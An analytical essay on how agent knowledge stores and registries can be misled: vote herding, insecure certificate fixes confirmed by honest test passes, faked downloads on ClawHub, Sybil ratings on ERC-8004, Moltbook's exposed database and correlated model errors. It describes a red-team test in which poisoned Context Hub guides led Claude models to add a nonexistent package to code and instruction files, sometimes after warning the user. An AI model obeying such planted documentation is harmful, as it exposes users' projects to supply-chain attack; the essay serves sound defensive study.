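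Users' reputation was only a little more informative. Among posts by highly reputable users, 34% were insecure, compared with 45% of the whole sample. This is a problem for a service that ties its agents to human reputation, because people earned that reputation from votes on all sorts of topics, and few of those votes involved checking security. Chishti and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's skill at one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another.

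A common type of insecure answer shows how this happens. When a program connects to a server, it checks a certificate, a digital document that proves the server's identity. If something is wrong with the certificate, the program stops with an error. The person answering suggests making the program accept every certificate. The connection then works, so the person who asked is grateful and readers with the same error vote for the answer. But anyone who controls the network can now pose as the server and read the passwords the program sends.

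In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Yasemin Acar and colleagues gave 54 Android developers programming tasks that involved security and privacy, and limited some of them to a single source of help. Developers who could use only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those who could use only the official documentation or books. However, the developers limited to the official documentation wrote significantly less working code. Votes may therefore have done a decent job of finding answers that solved the reader's immediate problem, but readers could not see whether those answers were secure.

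### One arbitrary upvote

Votes can also mislead because later voters see the earlier ones. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured this effect in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. They gave 4,049 comments one immediate upvote, gave 1,942 one immediate downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the assignment was random, the groups should not have differed in quality.

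The first reader of an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first reader of an untouched comment, and upvoted comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. The artificial downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other readers added enough extra upvotes to cancel the effect, and the final ratings did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments. People seem to have corrected ratings they thought were unfairly low but gone along with ratings that were too high.

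The site did not sort comments by rating, so the extra votes came from readers who saw the number. Stack Overflow normally puts the highest-scoring answers first, which adds a second effect, because more people read the answers at the top. In an extreme case, two equally good answers start with two votes and one vote, and each new voter picks an answer at random, with a probability equal to that answer's share of the votes so far. However many people vote, the first answer's expected share is two thirds, and in the long run it has a three in four chance of being ahead. Real voters also consider quality, which weakens the effect, but adding more voters does not necessarily remove an early lead that arose by chance.

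The result may not apply directly to agents. Muchnik and colleagues detected this herding in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in comments on information technology. Their subjects were also people, and language models may respond more or less strongly to a visible score.

Agents sharing a store, however, may correct downvotes less than the news site's readers did. Those readers could vote a comment back up because they still saw it. If a store ranks posts by their ratings, an early report of failure moves a post down the list, so fewer agents try it and fewer can report that it works. An early false report of success sends more agents to the post, and many of them will verify it if the fix is roughly adequate.

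### Is a report from use better than a vote?

Stack Overflow responds that an agent's verification differs from a reader's vote. The company writes that plausible answers have become easy to generate, but finding out which ones work in real use is still hard. A reader can upvote an answer because it looks competent or already has fifty votes. An agent that applies a fix can find that it fails, even if fifty agents before it reported that it worked. For example, if a post gives the wrong name for a setting, the program will fail however popular the post is.

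The argument is right for faults like that. Verification also helps when software changes, because an agent that tries an outdated answer today can report that it no longer works, while the old upvotes on the older site remain. Verifications can still lead to more verifications, since agents try the posts they see first, but the proportion that succeeded is harder to inflate through popularity alone.

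The certificate problem is different because the insecure fix works. Suppose an agent meets the error, applies a TIL that recommends accepting every certificate, and finds that the program connects and its tests pass. It truthfully reports that the fix worked as written. The next hundred agents can truthfully report the same, each from its own project and for a different owner. An attack might come months later, long after the agents' sessions have ended, or never. Unlike the reader of an answer, each of these agents ran the code, but none ran a test that would have detected the security hole.

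More reports do not help in such cases, and they can make matters worse. Suppose 55% of the fixes for some problem are secure, roughly the proportion in Mengsu Chen and colleagues' sample. If secure and insecure fixes work equally often, reports of success do not change that 55% at all. But secure code is often harder to set up, since the certificate has to be valid and the program has to find it. Say that secure fixes work as written 80% of the time and insecure ones 90%. After ten independent reports, all of them successes, the probability that the fix is secure is

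(0.55 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.55 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.45 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.27.

Ten honest reports that the fix worked have halved the chance that it is safe. The rates are invented, but the direction is plausible because, in Acar and colleagues' experiment, the developers with the safer sources had more trouble getting their code to work.

A check for correct code before publication, like the one Tech Times describes, would have the same weakness if it tested only whether the code runs. cq's VIBE check does at least look for advice that weakens security. Stack Overflow could add a separate question to its reports, asking whether anyone examined the fix for security, and how. An automated scanner can recognise code that accepts every certificate, but finding subtler security flaws takes a specialist, whose time costs far more than an agent's report. Chishti and colleagues note that verification varies widely, from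 quick automated checks to expert review. The store would have to show which kind of check a post received, because one specialist's finding that a fix is unsafe should outweigh a hundred reports that it worked.

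## Public registries where popularity and feedback were faked

Stack Overflow can trace a false report to the agent owner's account. Other public registries have required much less before counting a download, publishing a document or recording a rating. In 2026, researchers tested or measured the results in three of them: ClawHub, which distributes add-on instructions for a popular agent; Context Hub, which supplies programming documentation; and ERC-8004, a standard for rating agents on a blockchain.

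### ClawHub: 4,000 downloads by one person

OpenClaw, first released as Clawdbot and then briefly called Moltbot, is an AI assistant that runs on its user's computer and takes orders through messaging apps. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions for tasks such as analysing stocks or working in Excel. ClawHub is the public registry of these skills. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, compared it to a mobile app store in an interview with 404 Media.

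In early 2026, O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" that contained a harmless imitation of a backdoor, a hidden way into the user's computer. He told The Stack that he inflated its download count past 4,000 by sending the same request in a loop, which worked because ClawHub neither limited requests nor checked for repeat downloads by the same person. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

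A download count is weak evidence of a skill's quality, even when nobody has faked it. People download a skill before they try it, so a bad skill with an attractive description can collect downloads as quickly as a good one. A download also may not mean that anyone used the skill. The ClawHub page for tjefferson's *Clawhub Skills Stats*, a skill that looks up such figures, appears to show 396 downloads but only one installation.

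Peter Steinberger, who built OpenClaw, complained on X that people were treating a free hobby project, less than three months old, like a multi-million dollar business. He also said that most non-technical people should not install it. That is a reasonable defence of unfinished software, but by O'Reilly's account the registry's interface encouraged users to sort by a popularity figure that anyone could change.

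According to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, February 2026 reports of malicious skills prompted ClawHub to add two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and to block downloads of skills that the scanners flagged as malicious. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them installed programs that steal data from Mac computers. The creator of another had made its file larger than the scanners' limits. After Unit 42 reported the five, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Because only one team's findings are counted here, five is not a reliable estimate of how many malicious skills remained.

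Scanners check a skill's contents but don't prevent false download counts. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that made false counts possible again. By then, ClawHub's normal download route limited repeated requests and ignored duplicates, according to VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*. But the developers had left an internal function public, so anyone could bypass those limits by calling it directly, without an account, to raise the count.

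Scanning also works less well on skills than on ordinary programs. O'Reilly pointed out that a skill may consist only of harmless-looking sentences, and that the damage depends on how the model interprets them. A scanner that recognises known malware might not flag a sentence advising the agent to accept every security certificate.

### Context Hub: one approval instead of many votes

In *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng asked whether coding agents should have their own Stack Overflow. He had just launched Context Hub, which gives agents current documentation for programming interfaces. In about a week, his team and outside contributors had expanded it from fewer than 100 documents to almost 1,000. Ng hoped agents would report errors they found, and he promised strong safeguards for privacy and security.

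Context Hub lets agents rate a document up or down and add labels such as "accurate", "outdated" or "wrong-examples". Its *Feedback and Annotations* explains that these ratings go to the maintainers, who are supposed to use them to improve the text. Faking a thousand ratings might therefore mislead a maintainer but, unlike in cq, would not directly raise a score that other agents see. An agent can also attach its own note to a document, but the note stays on that computer.

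Other agents rely on the document's presence in the registry. Anyone can submit a document as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files, and it becomes available once a maintainer accepts it. One approval therefore gives a document the credibility that takes dozens of confirmations elsewhere.

Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if a maintainer approved a poisoned document. He discloses in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* that he develops LAP, a competing product. He wrote one guide to the payment service Stripe and another to Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Each guide recommended a nonexistent software package and told the agent to list it as a requirement in the project's instruction file, which later agents would read. Shmueli served the guides from his own computer, so other Context Hub users were never at risk. In March 2026, he ran the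 test 80 times with each of three Anthropic models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus.

| Model | Added the false package to the program | Added it to the instruction file | Warned the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | 80 of 80 runs | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

In some runs, Sonnet warned the user that the package looked suspicious but added it anyway. More reasoning effort seems to have helped Sonnet, which added the package to the program in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort settings and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. More effort made no difference to Haiku. Opus never added the package to the program, but it changed the instruction file in 15 of the 40 runs with the Stripe guide, ten of them at the higher settings, and in none of the runs with the Plaid guide. The two guides also differed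 in structure, so this difference may not be due to Stripe being the better-known company.

These percentages don't measure the chance that an attack on Context Hub would succeed, because Shmueli bypassed the approval step, the main obstacle an attacker would have faced. He also told the agents to use Context Hub and follow the setup steps in its documents. Many people would use such a tool that way, but it probably made the models more likely to follow the steps than a general request for a payment page would have. Newer models may also behave differently from those of March 2026.

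The evidence on the approval step is indirect. LAP reports that maintainers often accepted documentation within hours and that some core team members approved their own changes almost immediately. Meanwhile, three proposed security fixes had received no review. Someone filed a detailed vulnerability report on March 12, and the project assigned it to a core team member, but Shmueli found no public acknowledgement. Shmueli may have been unfair to his competitor in saying that the project had no file explaining how to report security problems, because Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*, a copy of the project's page from March 20, the day his audit began, lists one. SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks* also covered the demonstration.

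Ratings from agents would probably not have been a reliable second defence. An agent that tried to install a nonexistent package would get an error and could rate the document down. But if an attacker had published a working package under that name, the installation would succeed and an honest agent could rate the document up, just as it could confirm an insecure fix that passes its tests.

A similar fault affected Context7, another documentation server for coding agents. It let software library maintainers add instructions for AI assistants and passed these on unchanged, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Context7 had more than eight million downloads, and nothing suggests that anyone faked them, but a download count doesn't measure whether a particular instruction is reliable. Upstash, which develops Context7, published a fix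 on February 23, 2026.

### ERC-8004: ratings for less than a cent

A blockchain is a public record kept jointly by many computers. Anyone can create an address and write to the record for a small fee, without a central operator's approval. ERC-8004 uses such records to help agents with different owners judge one another before they trade. It has an identity registry, a reputation registry for ratings, and a planned validation registry for independent checks of agents' work. The ratings apply to agents rather than written entries, but they raise the same problem of how far to trust many positive reports from strangers.

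For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch there in January and February 2026 until May 13. They found no working validation registry on any of the three, so ratings were the only evidence of quality the standard provided. The table gives their main results, including the share of ratings they attributed to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many.

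| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers marked as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings marked as Sybil | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
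| Median fee per rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The contract's only rule against false reviewers is that an agent's owner or authorised operator cannot rate it. An owner can get around this by opening a second address. The standard warns that averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks, and its built-in summary function requires a list of reviewers to include. Users of the function must therefore know which reviewers to trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to provide this information did not yet exist.

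The average itself is also easy to manipulate, because the contract accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

(*n* + 1) × target − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still submit several ratings of 100. To raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target, an attacker needs *n* × (target − *m*) / (100 − target) ratings of 100, rounded up. For example, an agent with eight ratings averaging 85 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90. Most agents had fewer than eight ratings. Among ratings that used a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed one rating of 100 to reach 90, and between 68%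 and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

Honest reviewers can distort the average too, because the standard doesn't fix a scale. On Ethereum, the ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher. Some reviewers apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. A satisfied customer who entered 5 out of 5 would have lowered an average of scores out of 100 almost as much as one who entered 0.

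At the median fee of about a quarter of a cent, all 122,798 ratings on Base would have cost about $330. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on Base, among those whose payments they could identify, had received $0.70, or 259 times that fee. An attacker would not necessarily gain that much by changing a score, but almost any gain would cover the cost of a rating.

### How reliable is the Sybil label?

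A new blockchain address usually needs money for fees before it can submit a rating. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had first sent money to each reviewer and traced these payments back to their origin. If A funded B and B funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also combined groups across the three blockchains and treated reviewers with a common source as Sybils.

Strangers can have the same first funder. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, a company that sells it and sends it to the buyer's address, and two of them may use the same exchange. The study excluded smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that can hold and send money, but it doesn't mention excluding exchanges, which often pay customers from ordinary addresses. A platform that opened and funded wallets for its users would create the same pattern. Platforms of this general kind exist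 on Base, where an account associated with one called Nookplot registered 6,975 agent identities and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses.

The method can also miss false reviewers. In one case on Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of them then did nothing more. One operator had funded all 80 through a smart contract, a type of funder the main method leaves out. Xiong and colleagues found this group only by tracing the contract's transactions. They give no error rate for the method, so the percentages could be too high or too low.

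On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there. They rated only 312 agents, and on average each reviewer rated the same agent about eight times. Nearly three quarters of the ratings were exactly 70. This was almost certainly an automated operation, so on this blockchain, at least, the result does not depend much on exchange customers being mistaken for fake reviewers.

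It is less clear whether this was fraud. Among agents on BNB Smart Chain that still had ratings after the removal, scores typically rose by about nine points, so the Sybil ratings had been lowering them. Those ratings could have been sabotage, or they could have come from an automated testing service with a strict scale. On Ethereum, scores typically fell by 11 points, as one would expect if the removed ratings had promoted the agents. The effect there was greatest for agents that offered a working service, which are the ones a customer might hire.

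The figure for Base is harder to judge because it covers roughly 2,800 reviewers, and the detailed evidence of coordination concerns the largest groups. Two other findings still give reason to doubt the ratings. About two fifths of the rated agents on Base had no registration file, so it is unclear what customers could have been rating. Also, 159 agents had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two were essentially uncorrelated. If ratings measured quality, agents that scored well on one should have tended to score well on the other. This second test is weak because nearly all these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain.

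The study's most striking result, that 86.8% of rated agents on Base would have no ratings left, also depends on how one treats a group of reviewers with a common funder. Xiong and colleagues deleted all of the group's ratings. Counting the group as a single reviewer would leave every rated agent with at least one rating. This would be fairer to honest customers who happened to share an exchange, because they would keep some influence. It would also match how independent confirmations are counted, since 20 repetitions of one observation are still worth one observation. Xiong and colleagues propose something similar for future versions of the standard, a cap on how much each funder or group can contribute.

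### Proof of payment that nobody checked

A reviewer can attach proof of payment to a rating as evidence that they used the service. On Base, 770 ratings declared a payment. Xiong and colleagues marked 713 of them (92.6%) as Sybil, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. On Ethereum, only 40 ratings declared a payment or a completed task, and all 40 came from reviewers marked as Sybils.

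Xiong and colleagues' explanation is that the registry never checks the proof of payment, so a reviewer can enter anything. The registry does work this way, but that may not be the whole explanation on Base. In an appendix, they trace 669 of the 770 declared payments to real transactions. All but one went into a marketplace's shared account, which holds a client's money until the agent finishes the job. At least 612 of the ratings marked as Sybil therefore referred to real transactions, even if every unmarked rating was among the 669.

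A real payment does not prove that the reviewer made it or that the rated agent received it, and the shared account makes both hard to check. Reviewers may have copied references to other people's payments, or owners may have hired their own agents from second addresses. But some reviewers may have been honest customers whose wallets the same company had funded. In that case, the method mislabelled some of the best-supported ratings. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

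Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. If the registry checked that the money went from the reviewer to the rated agent, nobody could reuse a stranger's payment. Attacking a competitor would also become more expensive, because the attacker would first have to buy something from that competitor.

Self-promotion would remain fairly cheap, since an owner who pays their own agent gets most of the money back. If a marketplace kept 5% of each payment, a false rating backed by a $1 job would cost five cents plus the blockchain fee. Giving more weight to ratings backed by larger payments would raise this cost. A false rating backed by a $100 job would cost the owner $5, but it would also count for more than an honest customer's rating of a $1 service.

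### Moltbook: 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. On January 31, 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could use a key visible in the website's code to read and change its database, which recorded who owned each agent. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

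Moltbook did not limit how many agents a person could register, so a post with 88 votes from agents could have had the support of a single person. Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that the site also had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The number of people is only an estimate, because one person could have had several owner accounts. The average number of agents per owner could also mislead, because most owners may have had one or two agents while a few registered hundreds of thousands, and some agents may never have had an owner, since claiming an agent appears to have been a separate step from registering it.

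Counting owners instead of agents would have helped with that, but not with the exposed database. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that the leaked tokens served as the agents' proof of identity, so an attacker could act as any agent whose token they had. Wiz also edited an existing post without logging in. Moltbook closed the holes within hours of the report, but Wiz says the exposure raises questions about all posts, votes and reputation scores from that period.

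### The price of one false signal

| Registry | Signal | Cost of one false signal | Checks that would have raised the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | A download | One free web request | Counting one download per verified account, by every route |
| Context Hub | A document in the registry | Writing a plausible document and getting one approval | A second reviewer, checks on recommended packages, proof that "official" documents come from the company |
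| ERC-8004 | A rating | $0.0027 to $0.055, plus the cost of funding a new address if needed | Verified payment to the rated agent, a cap per funder |
| Moltbook | A vote by a new agent | A few free web requests | Limits on registration, counting votes by owner |

O'Reilly spent a little time and no money on his 4,000 false downloads. At the median fees, 4,000 false ratings would cost about $11 on Base and $220 on Ethereum. Even Ethereum's fee, by far the highest of the three, would deter only someone with very little to gain. Higher fees, like large deposits, would drive away honest reviewers too.

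An attacker can get around a limit on requests or ratings per account by opening more accounts. On ClawHub, such a limit would have stopped O'Reilly's loop, but not someone with 4,000 accounts. Limits per funder are harder to evade on a blockchain, where every payment is public. An attacker who knew about the rule could still fund each address from a different exchange and look like a group of unrelated customers.

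Human review is the main obstacle to faking approval on Context Hub. An attacker needs only one approval, but the reviewer may know the subject well enough to spot a false document. That could make approval the hardest of the four signals to fake, or nearly the easiest if maintainers accept new documents without reading them closely. An automatic check that every recommended package exists would have caught Shmueli's guides. A check on the package's age and publisher would be more useful against a real attacker, who could register the missing name. LAP also recommends cryptographic proof that a document marked "official" comes from the company it describes, because Context Hub let contributors apply that label themselves.

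*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, limits how much trust can flow into a group of accounts. If honest agents have extended ten units of trust to an attacker, the attacker can open a thousand more accounts that all vouch for one another, but the group still receives only ten units from the honest agents. To get more, the attacker has to win the trust of real participants. Honest newcomers have to do the same, and until someone extends trust to them, the system cannot distinguish them from the attacker's extra accounts.

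## Many agents reporting from one source

A cap on each funder's ratings works against someone who invents reviewers, but it doesn't help when a hundred real agents with a hundred honest owners read the same mistaken page of documentation and confirm the same entry. Bara calls a report that only repeats existing evidence an epistemic Sybil, because it multiplies the apparent support for a claim much as a Sybil attack multiplies voters. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a program that coordinates agents sends one document to five of them and counts their reports as five separate confirmations.

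### When a report adds nothing

An evidence root is the original observation or document that a report is ultimately based on. In Bara's example, three analysts predict that a company will default on its debts. If one has read the audited accounts, another has seen payment data from the company's banks and a third has interviewed its suppliers, their predictions have three roots. If all three worked from the same credit-rating report, their predictions have only one root, even if each wrote a long and different argument.

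Let Θ stand for the fact in question, such as whether Stripe really answers an excess of requests with the code 200. Let R stand for the reports that a store already holds, and Z for a new one. The new report adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side, called conditional mutual information, measures how much reading Z would reduce, on average, the uncertainty about Θ of someone who already knew R. If it is zero, reading Z should not change that person's beliefs about Θ. The definition doesn't refer to who wrote the report or how. A report that matches an earlier one word for word can therefore add a lot if its author made a separate observation, and a new argument from a new agent can add nothing.

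Copying also can't make up for weak evidence. If E is a root and Y is the whole collection of reports that agents derived from it alone, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E).

Bara calls this the no-minting principle. Agents can write any number of summaries, translations and critiques of a documentation page, but together these contain no more information about Stripe's behaviour than the page does. A second reading may still be useful, because one agent may notice a footnote that another missed.

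A language model's summary of a page may not derive from that page alone. An agent may spot a mistake in the page because of something the model learned in training. The training data is then a second root, though every agent that runs on the same model shares that root too.

### Two cases that look the same

Suppose an entry is as likely to be right as wrong, and each agent judges correctly 70% of the time. Two agents report that the entry is right. If the second merely copied the first, the probability that the entry is right is 0.700. If they checked it separately, the probability is

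0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845.

The store contains the same two reports either way. Any rule that looks only at the reports must give the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it will be wrong by 0.072 or more, half the distance between the two figures. Knowing that each agent is 70% accurate doesn't help, since that is true in both cases. A store needs some information about where the reports came from to get the right answer, and cq's confirmations don't include any.

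### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara measured the effect in an experiment with more than 20,000 calls to a language model. The agents, all copies of one small model in the class of Anthropic's Haiku, read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. A memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier figure, so an agent had to calculate the total. True revenues averaged about 500, and Bara made the memos imperfect, so the total a memo implied was typically off by about 50.

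The simplest way to combine several estimates is to treat each as a separate observation and become more certain with every one. This naive rule gives a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does, so coverage far below 0.95 means the rule is overconfident.

With one report on one memo, coverage was 0.940. With 32 reports on the same memo, it was 0.263, so the truth lay outside the range almost three times out of four. The extra reports reduced the standard deviation of the average's error only from about 96 to about 87. Under the naive rule's assumptions, it should have fallen to about 16.

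Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the naive rule and 0.860 for a rule that accounted for the shared memo. With 16 memos, one for each report, both rules had a coverage of 0.927. The naive rule therefore failed because the reports had a common origin, not because there were many of them.

The shared memo explains only part of the error. If the agents had made unrelated mistakes in reading it, the average of 32 reports would have had an error of about 52, nearly all of it from the memo itself. The actual error was 87 because copies of one model tended to make the same mistakes. Bara estimated the correlation between their reading errors at 0.719, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A rule that included this correlation had coverage between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports. Bara tried that rule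 only after the simpler one had failed, but estimated the correlation from 100 other fictional companies, so the test was still fair.

These numbers come from one small model and one kind of artificial document. The model was poor at the arithmetic. A better one might make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still be just as similar to each other. Bara tried a larger model but could not use it because it had no setting for the randomness of its answers, so it could not produce independent repetitions.

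### Removing reports that look alike

A store might try to find copied reports by comparing their texts. Bara tested a filter that grouped reports with similar explanations and counted each group once. For each of 200 fictional companies, four reports came from either one memo or four separate memos. Bara also replaced the explanations with stock texts, in either similar or different wording, without changing the estimates.

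The filter should have found more groups when there were more memos. Different wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, but going from one memo to four changed it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. A stricter or looser definition of "similar" did not solve the problem, because at every setting the filter either merged at least 85% of pairs from different memos or separated at least 85% of pairs from the same memo.

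Bara chose the wording to conflict with the true origin, so the test shows that such a filter can fail badly, but not that it usually does. Reports about the same page probably resemble one another more often than reports about different pages, but language models can easily reword a text, so resemblance is a poor guide to whether reports share a source. Spark's practice of counting a restatement as support for an older entry has the same weakness.

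### How much a hundred confirmations count

If reports share some of their errors, each should count for less than a whole report. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes giving each of *m* reports with a common origin the weight

1 / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.7, a hundred confirmations together count as

100 / (1 + 0.7 × 99) = 100 / 70.3 ≈ 1.4.

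A thousand would count as barely more than a hundred, because the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.43. If ρ is 0, the hundred count in full, and if ρ is 1, they count as one.

Statisticians use the same correction for surveys that question several people from one household or town. Wu offered it as an approximation, and Bara proved that it is exact when errors follow a bell curve, have the same spread and are equally correlated between every pair of reports. Confirmations are yes-or-no answers, so their errors don't follow a bell curve, and the formula is only a rough guide for a store of agent knowledge.

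The ρ in this formula must include everything the reports have in common. The 0.719 figure covers only the agents' reading errors, but the memo's own error also affected every report. Combining both sources of error using Bara's estimates gives a ρ of about 0.81, so the 32 reports counted as 1.2 independent reports.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Asking agents that run on different companies' models provides only a partly independent check, because the companies train on much of the same text and their models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate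 models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Newer models' errors are also correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers to a question was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

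In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from one model counted as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from different models would count as about 1.7. After agents saw one another's answers and revised their own, the differences within a team fell by 93%, but the error shared by the whole team was unchanged, so accuracy barely improved.

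AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the older models GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

| Who reported | Correlation of errors | Reports | Count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One small model reading one memo (Bara) | 0.81 | 32 | 1.2 |
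| One open model estimating quantities (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Different open models estimating quantities (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Three older models making forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Three leading models judging answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each, judging answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |

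The judges in the last row were right only about 63% of the time, even though that row looks best. Independent errors are of limited use if there are too many of them. When Hossain and colleagues combined small open models with leading ones, the count rose to 3.8, but a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

An average correlation can also understate how often all models are wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. If models are just as likely to make mistakes together when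 they check entries, some false entries will receive confirmations from every model and no flags.

In other cases some agents have the right answer but are outvoted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and on 98.4% of the questions at least one of them answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

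### When agreement between models still helps

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, is more optimistic about agreement between models. Four models from different companies each solved a problem once, and Liu used the answer most of them agreed on to choose among 12 candidate solutions. On a contest of 30 mathematics problems, this method picked the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a vote among one model's repeated answers. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was under three percentage points and could have been due to chance.

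Liu explains that a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. Models that fail tend to give different ones, so an answer that several models agree on is probably right. But an agent confirming an entry can only say yes or no, so all the agents that misjudge a false entry give the same verdict, even if their reasons differ. Asking each agent what it observed, such as the status code that Stripe returned, would be more informative, because agents that were guessing might then give different answers.

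In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) collected 48 programs that coding agents had written to the same specification, and ran each on a million test cases. If the programs' faults had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 cases, but they did so on 429. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Where the specification required the smallest circle enclosing three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages by agents from different companies.

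A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very faulty program accounted for more than half of the 387, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting was good at removing faults unique to one program, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared. Similarly, confirmations will probably expose an entry that only one careless agent would have written, but not one based on a misunderstanding common to most models.

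### Three hundred confirmations from one model

Suppose 300 agents running on the same model have confirmed Wilson's entry about Stripe's status codes. None has ever sent Stripe too many requests. Each read the same documentation page and judged that the advice made sense, so the 300 confirmations are in effect one reader's judgment of one page.

With a ρ of 0.8, close to the value from Bara's experiment, the 300 confirmations count as 1.25 independent ones. At the rates used earlier, the probability that the entry is right rises from 0.875 after the first confirmation to about 0.90 after all 300. If one more agent tested the service itself, using a different model and sharing no errors with the others, its confirmation would raise the probability to about 0.965, a larger increase than the last 299 confirmations produced together.

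Neither scoring rule described earlier would show this. In cq, the entry would score 1.0, the maximum. The Beta rule would give it 0.997, or 0.69 if the store counted all 300 as only 1.25 confirmations.

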